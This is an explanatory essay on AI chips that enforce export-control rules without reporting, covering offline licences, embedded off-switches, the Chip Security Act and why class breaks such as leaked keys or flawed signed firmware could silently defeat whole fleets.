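# Class breaks in AI chips that enforce rules without reporting

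## How a chip can enforce a rule without reporting

Advanced AI runs on specialised chips that few companies can make, and governments now treat those chips as a point of control. The United States, for example, restricts which countries may buy the best ones. Such controls rely on people outside the data centre finding out what happens inside it, through customs records, audits or forms that companies fill in. Several research groups have proposed that the chip enforce the rule itself. It might stop computing when its owner has no licence, or slow its links to other chips so that nobody can combine too many into one large machine.

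Silent enforcement means that a chip enforces a rule without reporting its use or its compliance to anyone. This protects the owner's privacy. But chips of one design are nearly identical and run the same software, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one may have found a way past the rule on all of them. Security engineers call such a flaw a class break because it defeats every device of the same design, not just the one attacked. A class break could disable a rule on every chip in use that the rule covers, and no report would show this.

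### The hardware terms

An AI chip such as Nvidia's H100 does huge numbers of multiplications and additions in parallel, which make up most of the work of training or running a neural network. A developer training a large model links hundreds or thousands of these chips together. Each chip carries firmware, which is low-level software, signed by the maker, that starts and controls the chip. Firmware runs beneath the operating system and the owner's programs, and the maker can replace it after the sale by issuing an update. The maker could therefore add a rule to chips that are already installed. For the same reason, anyone who can load different firmware onto a chip can remove the rule.

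Makers guard against this with digital signatures. The maker keeps a secret number, its private key, and uses it to compute a signature for each firmware file. Anyone with the matching public key can check that signature, and nobody without the private key can produce a valid one. In secure boot, the chip makes this check every time it starts and will not load a file that fails. That leaves a gap, because last year's firmware carries a perfectly good signature too, and an owner who dislikes a new rule could simply reinstall the version from before it. Rollback protection closes the gap with a counter that only goes up and stops the chip from loading firmware older than a set version. (It is no help against a flaw in a version that the counter still allows.)

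Secure boot and rollback protection keep a rule in place without informing anyone about it. This silent enforcement uses neither attestation nor telemetry. An attestation is a signed statement by a chip about its identity and the firmware it runs, valid only for the moment the chip gives it. The chip signs with its own private key, and the maker keeps a list of the matching public keys so that it can recognise each device. Telemetry is data that a device sends out regularly about its state or use.

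Much of this is already on the market. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, notes that Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists secure boot, rollback protection and a way to revoke keys. He infers that the chip must also have some memory that an owner cannot easily rewrite, since the rollback counter has to be stored somewhere. His design needs some of that memory, but he could not tell from public documents how much is free.

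### An offline licence, step by step

An offline licence is a signed file that lets one chip do a set amount of work before it needs a new licence. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and the research organisation RAND each proposed the idea in a January 2024 report. Petrie then tried to work out the simplest version that a chip maker could release as a firmware update.

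His licence holds the number of the device it is for, the licence's own number, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks of the chip's internal clock. The regulator signs the licence with its private key. The firmware contains the regulator's public key, so the maker's signature on the firmware also stops anyone from replacing it with another regulator's key. The chip then follows this routine.

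1. It starts up, and secure boot checks the firmware.
2. The firmware looks in the chip's permanent memory for a licence and applies four tests. The device number must match this chip. The licence number must be higher than that of any licence the chip has used before. The allowance must be a sensible quantity (not a negative one, say). The regulator's signature must be valid.
3. If no licence passes, the chip shows an error asking for one and does no computation until the owner supplies it.
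4. If a licence passes, the chip records its number as used, adds the allowance to a meter, and works normally.
5. The meter counts down with every clock cycle. At zero the chip halts and goes back to step 2.

The device number prevents an owner from buying one licence and copying it to thousands of chips, and the licence number prevents the same licence file from working forever.

Petrie's example licence allows a million billion (10^15) clock cycles. He does not convert that into time, but at an assumed two billion cycles a second it would last 500,000 seconds, a little under six days. Clock cycles are a crude measure because they track how long a chip runs, not how much useful arithmetic it does. The meter drops at the same rate for a weather forecast as for a language model. Petrie chose cycles partly because he wanted only to turn chips on or off, every AI chip can count its own cycles,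 and a chip with several clocks can compare them to detect tampering. Counting cycles also protects privacy, though he does not press this point, because it does not require inspecting the owner's work.

Keeping a record of used licences is difficult, because an owner who can rewrite the memory that holds the record can wipe it and start again. Petrie suggests using the same kind of one-way storage that holds the rollback counter, tiny fuses that the chip can blow but not restore. A chip has few of these to spare, perhaps tens or hundreds of bits. Suppose, for illustration, that a chip has 50 spare bits, uses one for each licence and works for five years. Each licence then has to last more than five weeks. Every restart also uses up a licence, because any unused allowance disappears when the chip loses power. Petrie accepts making each licence bigger to compensate, but a bigger licence also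 means a longer wait before a regulator's refusal to renew has any effect.

The scheme enforces its rules only through that refusal. A stolen chip works until its licence runs out, then stops. A smuggler who wants to keep a chip running has to file a false licence application. If someone's model turned out to have very dangerous abilities, the regulator could withhold licences from everyone.

### Four degrees of contact

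Designs for on-chip enforcement differ in how much they report to outsiders. At one extreme, the maker builds in a fixed limit, ships the chip, and has no further contact with it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) describes a proposal of this type, which grew out of a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. The proposal would hold a chip's connections below one gigabyte a second, except within an authorised group of chips. A fixed rule reveals nothing about the chip's owner, but it cannot be updated as training methods change. Startups have already trained models of up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) across continents at ordinary internet speeds, so a speed limit set at the factory looks less useful every year.

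A licence that the owner must renew needs a bit more contact, as in Petrie's firmware design. In the RAND version, as Ansari recounts it, a chip with an expired licence drops to 1% of its normal performance. A separate design by Petrie scatters thousands of small off-switches across the chip, and each needs fresh authorisation to keep its own piece of circuitry working. Ten thousand of them, at 40,000 transistors each, would take up 0.5% of an H100.

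With attestation on request, an outsider can ask the chip a question, such as which firmware it runs or roughly where it is, and get a signed reply. To check location, a trusted server sends the chip a challenge and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a fast enough reply means that the chip is within a certain distance of the server. Ansari cites an estimate by two researchers, Brass and Aarne, that a few dozen such servers would be enough, at a cost of under a million dollars over several years. The outsider learns about the chip only at the moment of the reply, not in the weeks before or after.

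Continuous telemetry is at the other end of the range. Cloud companies already collect a lot of it about their own machines, such as chip-hours, power draw and network traffic, to bill customers and catch fraud. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software is another example. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that it can track processors for US government audits.

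Offline licensing, as Petrie describes it, involves what he calls "occasional reporting", though it is often treated as a scheme with none. Owners have to apply for licences. For an air-gapped site, meaning one with no outside network connection, Petrie has the owner collect the chips' device numbers and send them to the regulator, by email if need be. The application could also require the owner's name, the purpose of the work and the location of the chips. When a chip first receives the new firmware, Petrie wants an attestation that the rollback counter has gone up. To stop owners from hoarding licences in case the regulator cuts them off, he suggests that regulators ask for attested proof that the old licences are spent before issuing more. A chip with no secure memory for recording used licences must get the regulator's permission every time it starts.

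The regulator still learns little from offline licensing. It learns which chips exist, who claims to own them, and roughly how fast each chip uses its allowance, since a request for more cycles loosely implies that the last batch is gone. It does not learn what anyone computed. A chip reports nothing at all only if it enforces a fixed rule with no contact. Offline licensing comes close to this, and how close depends on how many of the extras the regulator requires.

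### Why anyone wants silence, and who proposes it

One reason to avoid reporting is that a record of how a company uses its chips shows when it is training a model, how large the effort is and perhaps what sort of model it is, all of which its competitors would like to know. Ansari relays warnings from Sastry and colleagues about personal privacy and about leaks of strategic and commercial secrets, and from Heim, Anderljung and Belfield that intrusive monitoring of computing threatens civil liberties. Privacy law is also an obstacle, especially where data would travel between Europe and the United States. An air-gapped site can't send telemetry without ceasing to be air-gapped, and the owners of such sites, who may be handling state secrets or a company's most valuable model, disconnect them on purpose. A chip that enforces a rule without reporting seems to avoid these problems. Ansari doubts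 that they can be avoided completely, and holds that perfect privacy and perfect verification conflict.

Three reports did most to spread the idea of enforcing rules on the chip itself. Aarne, Fist and Withers wrote one for CNAS, and Kulp and colleagues wrote one for RAND. In the third, Petrie and colleagues propose a flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, which is a second processor that sits with the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure, watches all the instructions and data going in and out, and applies whatever rules the parties have agreed. None of the three proposes a system that reports nothing at all. By Ansari's account, the flexHEG processor could issue verifiable records of how much computation a training run used, and its licences would lapse unless a set of governments renewed them. Petrie and colleagues also concede that fully automatic compliance checking on the device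 is unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see it as a violation of their sovereignty. A chip that doesn't report what it does would answer the complaint about spying, but it wouldn't satisfy a government that objects to having a foreign rule inside its chips at all.

### What exists and what is still a design

Ansari's April 2026 paper is the most systematic attempt to separate mechanisms that work from those that exist only as designs. It grades 20 mechanisms on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" means working prototypes or products exist. "Near-term" means the mechanism needs engineering but no new science. "Requires R&D" means the idea is plausible but no working prototype exists, and "speculative" means there is no clear way to build it. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious grade.

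Ansari sorts the mechanisms by purpose, into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Sorting the ones that bear on a chip's behaviour by degree of contact instead, which is an inference from the descriptions, gives this:

| Mechanism | Degree of contact | Ansari's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit on links, built into the chip | Fixed rule | Speculative |
| Counter that halts the chip at a set number of operations | Fixed rule | Requires R&D |
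| Off-switches that need periodic authorisation | Renewable licence | Requires R&D |
| Attestation good enough to resist a state that holds the chip | On request | Requires R&D |
| Attestation using today's commercial features | On request | Near-term |
| Location check by timed reply, in software | On request | Near-term |
| Cloud providers' usage and billing records | Continuous telemetry | Currently deployable |

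Mechanisms that report less tend to be further from deployment. The other measures that Ansari grades as currently deployable, such as physical inspections, export controls, power monitoring and the refusal of cloud accounts, all work from outside the chip. At least one partial exception comes from a neighbouring market, where Nvidia built restrictions on cryptocurrency mining into some of its graphics products in 2021. But although people have designed ways for AI chips to enforce rules without reporting, no one is running them yet.

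Estimates of when hardware-enforced licensing could be ready vary. Petrie guessed in 2024 that a proof of concept would take three months and a sturdier version six, with chips in the field running it within a year. In 2026, Ansari still lists it among the mechanisms without a prototype, and cites a CNAS estimate of 18 months to four years for development, plus another four years for the chips to spread widely enough. Part of the gap comes from different standards. Petrie says his version would not withstand physical attacks on the hardware, and aims only to make them expensive and hard to repeat across thousands of chips. Ansari has treaties between rival states in mind. For those, the paper recommends tamper-evident hardware, on which physical interference leaves marks an inspector can find, but does not require hardware that nobody can ever break into. Today's chips do not meet even that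 lower standard. The H100's security features are designed to protect cloud customers from one another, and RAND found that they do not protect the chip's own operation from someone with physical access to it.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act (H.R. 3447 in the House of Representatives and S. 1705 in the Senate) is the closest American law has come to the proposals above, but it had not become law as of early December 2026. Its aim is also narrower. *H.R. 3447 / S. 1705, Chip Security Act* (2026), an endorsement by the advocacy group FDD Action, describes the purpose as detecting and preventing the smuggling of advanced chips to countries and users that are not allowed to have them.

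The details have shifted between versions. One detailed text is the one that a Michigan congressman, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June as an addition to the House's annual defence bill. Within a year of enactment, the Secretary of Commerce would have to require every covered chip that goes abroad to have a "chip security mechanism", something that allows reliable checking of whether the chip has ended up in a forbidden destination. The Secretary could choose different mechanisms for different regions and buyers. The choices include:

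- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- periodic confirmations, by a US-headquartered company or another that the Secretary trusts, that all the chips are accounted for;
- location checks by timed signals to trusted servers.

The bill calls the confirmations "attestations", meaning that a company vouches for its stock, and no chip has to sign anything. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) counts about four options in the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March, and notes that Commerce could satisfy the act by picking just one. She also objects that "periodic" audits need not be surprise audits.

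Rehman disclaims any legal expertise, but her account of the bill's deadlines is reliable because she quotes them. The May 2025 version gave Commerce 180 days to have the mechanisms in place, and the March 2026 version gives it a year. Stronger mechanisms could take about four years, two for a study and two more for a rule. A small change in wording matters more for silent failures. Under the March version, the final rule had to require companies to tell the Bureau of Industry and Security whenever a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was where it should be, or when there was evidence of tampering. Under Huizenga's June version, the rule "may" include this requirement.

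The Chip Security Act would become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, reported that the act was set to go into the Senate's version with two other bills on chip exports. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed all three. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a defence bill, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said he supported attaching the measures to the defence bill. Faisal wrote the next day that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed and, citing Bloomberg, that the combined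 package might appear within days. Passage is likely but not settled. *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (Marketplace, 2026) quotes the head of an advocacy group that favours AI safety rules, who puts the chance that at least a couple of the measures pass at up to 65%.

Whatever its final wording, the act is about where chips are. It does not limit what an owner may do with a chip that is in a permitted place, and every mechanism on the list works by reporting something to someone outside. Huizenga's text states that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require features that might hinder a chip's performance, and gives a kill switch and geofencing (disabling a chip outside a permitted area) as examples. An offline licence that halts the chip would seem to fit that description, though the text does not forbid such features. The text also does not cover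 chips inside the United States, which would make up a large part of the chips subject to any general limit on training.

The study of stronger mechanisms that would follow two years after enactment would leave a small opening for rules on use. The Secretary would have to look at ways of preventing "unauthorized use" of chips as well as their diversion, and estimate what it would cost someone to defeat each mechanism at scale.

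## What makes a flaw a class break

The effort needed to defeat a rule across a whole fleet depends on how much the first success helps with the next one. Some attacks must be repeated in full on every chip, while others need nearly all the work on the first chip and little more for the rest. Bruce Schneier explained the difference for general readers in a short January 2017 essay, *Class Breaks*, which defines a class break as a vulnerability that breaks "not just one system, but an entire class of systems".

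His example is the door lock. Picking a mechanical lock takes skill and time, and someone who has picked one faces the same job again at the next door. Hotels now use electronic locks, and an attacker who finds a flaw in one design may be able to make a card that opens every lock of that design. If the attacker publishes the software for making the card, people with no skill can do it too.

This happened seven years later, more or less as he described. In March 2024, Ian Carroll, Lennert Wouters and other researchers announced that they could open Saflok hotel locks, made by the Swiss company Dormakaba. Schneier (2024) relayed in *Security Vulnerability in Saflok's RFID-Based Keycard Locks* that the locks were on 3 million doors in 13,000 properties across 131 countries. The researchers had told Dormakaba in September 2022, and upgrades began in November 2023, according to ASIS's *Security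 Vulnerability Allows Intruders to Unlock Hotel Rooms Using Forged Keycards*. By the time of the public announcement, hotels had updated only 36% of the locks, which left about 1.9 million doors vulnerable. The locks have no internet connection, so a technician has to go from door to door to update them. Schneier guessed that many would never be fixed.

In the 2017 essay, Schneier also compares two kinds of risk that insurers know well. Burglaries and house fires strike a few homes in a neighbourhood each year, while a flood strikes all of them or none. Suppose each chip in a fleet of 100,000 has a 1% chance a year of escaping its rule. If the chips fail separately, about 1,000 escape every year, and the number varies little from year to year. If they fail together, none escape in 99 years out of 100, and all 100,000 escape in the other. The average is the same, but when chips fail together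 the regulator can learn very little from a long clean record. Unlike floods, attackers study the defences, as Schneier points out, and they keep using a class break until someone fixes it.

### Four conditions

Schneier does not list the conditions for a class break, but his account implies four:

- The devices share the flaw, because they share a design, a piece of code or a key.
- Whoever finds the method can pass it on to people who could not have found it themselves.
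- Each further device costs little, compared with what the attacker gains from it.
- The flaw persists on enough devices, for long enough, to be worth using.

How long a flaw lasts depends a lot on where it is. The maker can correct a mistake in firmware with an update, but not one in code built permanently into the silicon. In 2018 Kate Temkin, a member of a group that documents the Nintendo Switch games console, found a permanent flaw in the console's Nvidia chip, in the start-up code that is supposed to check the firmware. Silicon Republic's *Researcher finds 'unpatchable' vulnerability in Nintendo Switch consoles* (2018) reported that the flaw affected every Switch then available, about a year after the console's launch. Only newly made consoles could include a fix, according to MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices. The attack required physical access,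 which the owner of an AI chip already has.

### Five cases

A published software exploit, a ready-made program that takes advantage of a flaw, meets all four conditions. The chips run the same firmware, anyone can download the program, and running it on another chip takes almost no extra effort. The number of vulnerable chips falls only as owners install a fix, and the owners who most want to escape the rule have no reason to install one.

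A leaked signing key does the same damage, even though nothing in the chip is faulty. An attacker can use the maker's key to sign firmware that leaves the rule out, or the regulator's key to write any number of licences for any chip. In his paper on firmware licensing, Petrie notes that an attacker could get the same effect as stealing the maker's key by having an employee add a back door to the firmware or produce a modified version. As protection, he suggests requiring several regulators to sign each licence, perhaps two-thirds of an approved group. That protects only licences, so the maker's key would need some similar protection.

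A physical attack that has to be repeated on every chip is usually not a class break. The chips share the weakness and an expert can teach the method, but each further chip takes real work, as with picking mechanical locks. Ansari finds it economically implausible that even a state with a specialised laboratory would edit or probe thousands of chips one at a time. Ansari considers a back door inserted during design, manufacture or packaging the more serious threat, since every chip in the production run would contain it.

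Ansari's judgement seems right for delicate work on the silicon, but cruder hardware work can be done on an industrial scale. In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) cite November 2023 reports of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for use in AI data centres. They also note that the microscopes and ion-beam tools needed for the delicate work are getting cheaper.

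A physical attack on one chip can still become a class break if it yields something that works on the others. Copy-protection engineers argued about this two decades ago under the name "break once, run everywhere". Peter Biddle, defending Microsoft's Palladium security design, held that it resisted such attacks when each machine held its own secret, because hacking one machine would not reveal another's. David Wagner (2002), in *Re: Cryptogram: Palladium Only for DRM*, replied that this depends on the application. A film copied off one machine will play on all of them, even if a unique key protected it. Unique keys protect a fleet of AI chips only as long as nobody can use one chip's key on behalf of another, and the worry about extracted attestation keys is that someone could.

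A maker's faulty update can cause a class break without an attacker. If a release accidentally leaves out the licence check, every chip that receives it stops enforcing the rule, and owners don't have to learn a method or pay for one. Nvidia once accidentally disabled its own limit on cryptocurrency mining this way.

Stealing a licence for one chip is not a class break. Petrie ties each licence to one device number and one use, so the thief gains only a few days' use of one chip, provided that owners cannot rewrite the number.

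### The cost of disabling N chips

Let F be the cost of finding the method and m the cost of using it on one chip. Disabling N chips then costs

F + mN

which is F/N + m for each chip.

Security evaluators already separate these two costs. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024), guidance for laboratories that test smartcards, distinguishes the cost of demonstrating an attack from the cost of repeating it, for example with a script that someone has put on the internet. The FIDO Alliance's *FIDO L1+ Application of Attack Potential* (2021) applies the same split to software for logging in securely, and notes that creating an attack generally takes most of the attacker's resources and skill. Neither document is about AI chips, but both support the idea that F is often large and m small.

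Suppose the method costs $5 million to find. m might be $1 if using the method means running a program, and $2,000 if it means opening up the hardware. The $2,000 covers four hours of a technician's time at $125 an hour ($500) and a one-in-twenty chance of ruining a $30,000 chip ($1,500). All of these figures are illustrative assumptions.

| Chips disabled (N) | Cost per chip if m = $1 | Cost per chip if m = $2,000 |
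|---|---|---|
| 100 | $50,001 | $52,000 |
| 1,000 | $5,001 | $7,000 |
| 10,000 | $501 | $2,500 |
| 100,000 | $51 | $2,050 |

At a hundred chips the two methods cost almost the same, and neither is worth it. At 100,000 chips the program costs $5.1 million in total and the hardware method costs $205 million. At that scale F adds little to the cost per chip, so m determines how dangerous the flaw is to a large fleet. F drops to zero for everyone else once someone publishes the method, and AI tools that find flaws may lower it for the first attacker too.

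Even $2,050 is cheap next to a $30,000 chip that its owner otherwise can't use. Ansari's standard for commercial and non-state attackers is that getting around the rule should cost more than complying with it, and the hardware method in this example could easily cost less. The work is a bigger obstacle than the money. At four hours each, 100,000 chips would keep 200 technicians busy for a year. All 200 would know about the operation, and each chip might carry marks that an inspector could find.

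### Flawed firmware that still has a valid signature

A maker can fix a firmware flaw and still leave the old version in circulation. Suppose version 6 of the firmware has a flaw that disables the licence check, and the maker corrects it in version 7. Version 6 still has a genuine signature, so a chip whose rollback counter stands at 5 or 6 will load it, even years later. Only a chip whose counter has reached 7 will reject it. Petrie concludes that a single flawed release could remain usable indefinitely on chips whose owners last updated them before that release came out.

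So the flaw can also affect chips that weren't running version 6 when someone discovered it. An owner whose chips still run version 5, which enforces the rule properly, can read about the flaw and deliberately install version 6. Secure boot treats this as an ordinary upgrade.

The fix is to release version 7 and raise the counter on every chip. The maker can do this at the factory for new chips, but needs the owner's cooperation for chips already sold. Even an honest owner has a reason to wait, because a chip that has moved past a version cannot go back if the new one turns out to be unstable. To get owners to install licensing firmware in the first place, Petrie suggests a legal requirement or, failing that, making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future purchases. Owners would presumably need the same pressure again for every security fix. Petrie also wants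 chips to attest to their counter value, but strictly silent enforcement would rule that out, so the regulator could not tell an updated chip from one still vulnerable to the old flaw.

### Different designs in different chips

The main design defense against class breaks is to make chips differ, so that a flaw in one design defeats only some of them. O'Gara and colleagues suggest doing this by building key parts of the chip from circuits that the maker can reconfigure, where performance allows.

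Using several chip designs can make losing the whole fleet much less likely, but smaller losses become more frequent. Suppose four designs each make up a quarter of the fleet, and each has an independent 10% chance of a break in a given year. The chance that all four break is one in 10,000, compared with one in ten for a fleet with a single design. But the chance that at least one breaks rises from 10% to 34%, and the average share of the fleet lost is still 10%.

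A company that wants 25,000 unrestricted chips can also choose to buy only the design with the known flaw, so it doesn't have to defeat all four. For an attacker who wanted to disable the whole fleet, diversity would multiply F but not change m. If F is $5 million for each of four designs and m is $1, disabling 100,000 chips would cost $201 each, still far below the $2,050 of the hardware method.

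AI chips are becoming somewhat more varied. O'Gara and colleagues describe Nvidia's dominance as under pressure from chip projects at Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI. But different makers may still use the same security component. According to Ansari, the flexHEG proposal for a separate guarantee processor recommends OpenTitan or Caliptra, two open-source designs for the part of a chip that the rest of its security depends on. Open designs let outsiders look for mistakes, which is a good reason to use them, but a mistake that everyone missed would be in the chips of every maker that used the design.

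### Thousands of off-switches in one chip

In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes putting both the defences and the variety inside each chip. His design uses thousands of small off-switches, which he calls security blocks. Each block does an essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data one way or the other, but only while it has an allowance.

The allowance is zero when the power comes on. The block generates a random number, and the owner passes that number to whoever authorises use of the chip. The authoriser signs a licence for that exact number. The block checks the signature against a public key built into its wiring, adds to its allowance, and subtracts one for every operation it performs. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing operations and the chip's calculations go wrong. Because each licence is for a fresh random number,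 an old one is useless, and the main design needs no permanent record of used licences. It therefore avoids the shortage of one-way storage that limits Petrie's firmware scheme.

An attacker has to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuitry around them. Petrie argues that this reverses the usual disadvantage of defenders, who lose if a single attack succeeds. He mainly considers a secret project with a billion dollars and a lot of hardware expertise that is trying to unlock 10,000 chips or more.

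Putting thousands of blocks in each chip raises the formula's m for physical attacks, since each chip now needs thousands of delicate alterations. It does much less against a mistake in the block's design, because every copy has the same mistake and a method that works on one may work on all of them at once. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several kinds of block in each chip. Some would use a stored counter instead of random numbers, others would use secret keys shared in advance instead of public keys, and others would use no cryptography, only a large stored secret that each licence partly reveals.

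Mixing designs within a chip protects better than spreading them across different chips, because the attacker can no longer pick the weakest. Suppose a chip has four kinds of block, each again with an independent 10% chance of being broken. If every kind controls enough of the chip to spoil its work, all four have to fail before an attacker can use the chip freely, and the chance of that is one in 10,000. Spreading the four designs across different chips would instead leave a 34% chance of losing at least a quarter of the fleet. The assumption of independence is weak, though, because one company's engineers would probably design all four kinds with the same tools and could make the same mistake in each.

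Ansari's more practical doubt is that 40,000 transistors per block may be too few once the designer adds protection against the physical attacks that smartcard makers have learned to expect. This seems to be a problem of block size more than of principle, since 10,000 blocks three times as large would still use only about 1.5% of an H100's transistors.

### What the blocks would still share

Varying the circuits doesn't protect against a stolen key. Petrie's design builds the public key into the wiring so that nobody can misconfigure it, but this also prevents anyone from replacing it. If the matching private key leaked, whoever had it could license every block that relies on that public key for as long as the chip works. Petrie proposes a different key for each batch of chips, so that one leak would compromise only one batch. But if the authority stored the private keys together, a single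 break-in could expose all of them.

He also wants the keys kept in hardware security modules, which are hardened devices for storing and using them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a survey, cites a hardware-security expert who said that researchers had broken the security of these modules whenever they obtained one. This is one person's account, and a regulator's module would be in a guarded building rather than an attacker's laboratory, but it is still a reason not to rely on the module alone.

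Losing the keys would be as bad as having them stolen. Petrie notes that if an attacker destroyed every copy, the chips would stop for good. He therefore recommends keeping backups in several places, although each backup is another copy to guard against theft.

The chips also all get their licences from the same authority. If it approves a false application, or an intruder takes control of its systems, the licences it issues are genuine and every kind of block will accept them. Petrie's best answer is a quorum, in which several independent parties must cooperate before anyone can use the keys. This spreads the risk across institutions, provided they are independent and do not all approve whatever the first one approves.

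### How long new hardware takes to replace old

Diversity limits the damage from a hardware flaw, but fixing the flaw takes a new chip. O'Gara and colleagues take some comfort from how fast AI chips go out of date. They assume that chips last about three years, or that a new generation arrives every two years, and argue that if each generation fixes the known flaws of the last, attackers have to keep starting again.

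The same figures are less reassuring for a regulator. Suppose someone finds a hardware flaw just after a new generation goes on sale. The maker sells flawed chips for two more years, and the last of them run for another three, so the flaw survives for five years. Petrie cites an estimate by Emberson and Owen that the stock of computing power in Nvidia chips doubles every ten months. At that pace, the flawed stock would grow to more than five times its original size before the first corrected chip shipped. Corrected chips could supply half of all the computing power within another ten months, but the old ones would still work for anyone who wanted to avoid the rule.

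*Verifying International Agreements on AI* expects that, without a major effort that might extend to replacing millions of chips, rules enforced on the AI chip itself will have flaws that can't be repaired, especially if the rules are complex or change over time. It raises the alternative of putting the checking in separate hardware. Tightening security on the AI chip can mean delaying or redesigning the whole product, which chip makers have strong commercial reasons to avoid. A separate device could still suffer a class break, but its owner could replace it without discarding the AI chip.

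## Why the failure could go unseen

The worst outcome of a class break is that the regulator goes on relying on a rule that no longer works. Whether silent enforcement makes this likely depends on four premises:

1. The chips in the fleet share a design.
2. Sooner or later, someone will find a class break in that design.
3. A chip that obeys the rule and a chip that has escaped it both send the regulator nothing.
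4. Nobody else will tell the regulator in time.

If all four are true, enforcement can end across the whole fleet unnoticed. This is an inference from how the proposed designs work, not a finding of any study. Silent chips send nothing by definition, so most of the doubt is about who looks for flaws and who talks about them.

### Will someone find a break?

Using several chip designs would weaken the first premise only if the designs shared neither a signing key nor a licensing authority.

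A licence check is a small piece of software, so engineers could test it exhaustively or even prove it correct. That would remove many flaws, but it would not protect against a stolen key, and the rule depends on more than the check. Petrie lists possible failures in the meter that counts clock cycles, in the comparison between the meter and the allowance, and in the mechanism that halts the chip.

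The skill to find flaws is not especially rare. In the RAND study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart (2017) examined zero-day flaws, which have no publicly released fix. They concluded that any serious attacker can probably get an affordable zero-day exploit for almost any target. The group whose work they studied took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw it had found into a working exploit.

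AI is making it cheaper to search for flaws. *HoF-Bench* (2026) tested ten inexpensive models on flaws that AI systems had already found in real software. No single run found most of them, but repeated scans by several models did. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google said it had for the first time caught an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes AI helped develop.

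None of this evidence is about AI chips, and "sooner or later" doesn't specify how likely a break is while the chips are still in use, which is what matters. If the chance were 20% a year, to take an illustrative figure, the chance that someone finds a break within three years would be 49%. At 2% a year it would be only 6%, so the premise could fail for a very well-built chip with a short working life. Schneier still advises designers to assume that class breaks can happen and to build systems that stay secure anyway.

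### What silence tells the regulator

An alarm without a battery is quiet whether or not the house is on fire. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes the same point about a silent chip:

P(works | silence) = P(silence | works) × P(works) / [P(silence | works) × P(works) + P(silence | broken) × P(broken)]

P(works) is the probability that the rule still works, and the vertical bar means "given". A silent chip sends nothing whether the rule works or is broken, so P(silence | works) and P(silence | broken) both equal 1. The denominator then adds up to 1, and the expression reduces to P(works). The silence should therefore not change the regulator's estimate of whether the rule still works.

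Its confidence should still fall over time, because every year brings another chance of a break. If that chance is 20% a year, the chance that enforcement still holds after three silent years is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%. This calculation assumes that the rate stays the same and that nobody repairs a break. The table repeats it for other illustrative rates.

| Years of silence | 5% chance of a break a year | 10% a year | 20% a year |
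|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 90% | 80% |
| 3 | 86% | 73% | 51% |
| 5 | 77% | 59% | 33% |

Silence also prevents the regulator from learning how likely a break is. Suppose it initially considers a 5% and a 40% yearly chance of a break equally likely. If the chips had an alarm that always went off when the rule broke, three quiet years would raise the probability of the lower figure from 50% to 80%. Without an alarm, three years of silence leave that probability at 50%, and the regulator could run the scheme for a decade without learning anything about how strong the chips are.

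Offline licensing could give the regulator some sign of a break, because owners have to apply for new licences, and an owner who has disabled the check no longer needs them and might stop applying. But this would expose only careless owners, since a careful one would keep applying at the usual rate, which takes almost no effort. The holder of a smuggled chip would never have applied at all, so the regulator would see no change.

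### Failures that stop the chip

A licence check can also fail by stopping a licensed chip, and the chip's owner will complain at once. If a faulty update halted 10,000 licensed chips, the regulator would probably hear about it the same day. Owners would have no reason to complain if the update instead let the same number of chips run without a licence.

The maker and the regulator therefore hear complaints about every case in which the check is too strict and none in which it is too lax. A maker that responds to its customers would tend to loosen the check over time, though this is a guess about incentives, and no one has observed it in AI chips.

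An absence of complaints is, if anything, a slight sign that chips have escaped the rule, because escaped chips are no longer halted by mistake. Suppose the check wrongly halts one chip in a thousand each month. A fleet of 100,000 would then produce about 100 complaints a month, but only about 50 if half the fleet had escaped. The regulator would have to know the normal number very well to notice the drop, and an owner with something to hide could file a few false complaints.

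### What outsiders could reveal

The regulator does not have to rely on the chips for its news. A security researcher might publish the flaw, an employee might report an employer, or the maker might find the problem and own up. Outside signs, such as a data centre's power use or the price of restricted chips on the black market, might give something away as well. How much any of these helps depends on what the regulator doesn't know, and there are three separate things it may not know:

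- whether a flaw exists;
- whether anyone is using it;
- on how many chips.

A published exploit shows the regulator that a flaw exists, but not how many chips it has been used on. In a fleet of 100,000 chips, owners might have used it on none, 500 or all of them, and the regulator would have to decide whether to force an emergency update without knowing which. If the finder keeps the exploit private, the regulator does not even learn that the flaw exists.

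Even a published flaw can go unrecognised as a security problem, or be described as less serious than it is. Ablon and Bogart found six flaws that someone had discussed openly, on a mailing list or in a blog or book, without anyone publicly recognising them as security problems. In another case, the official entry in the public catalogue of flaws described a bug that could crash a system, but the researchers had found that it could give an attacker higher privileges.

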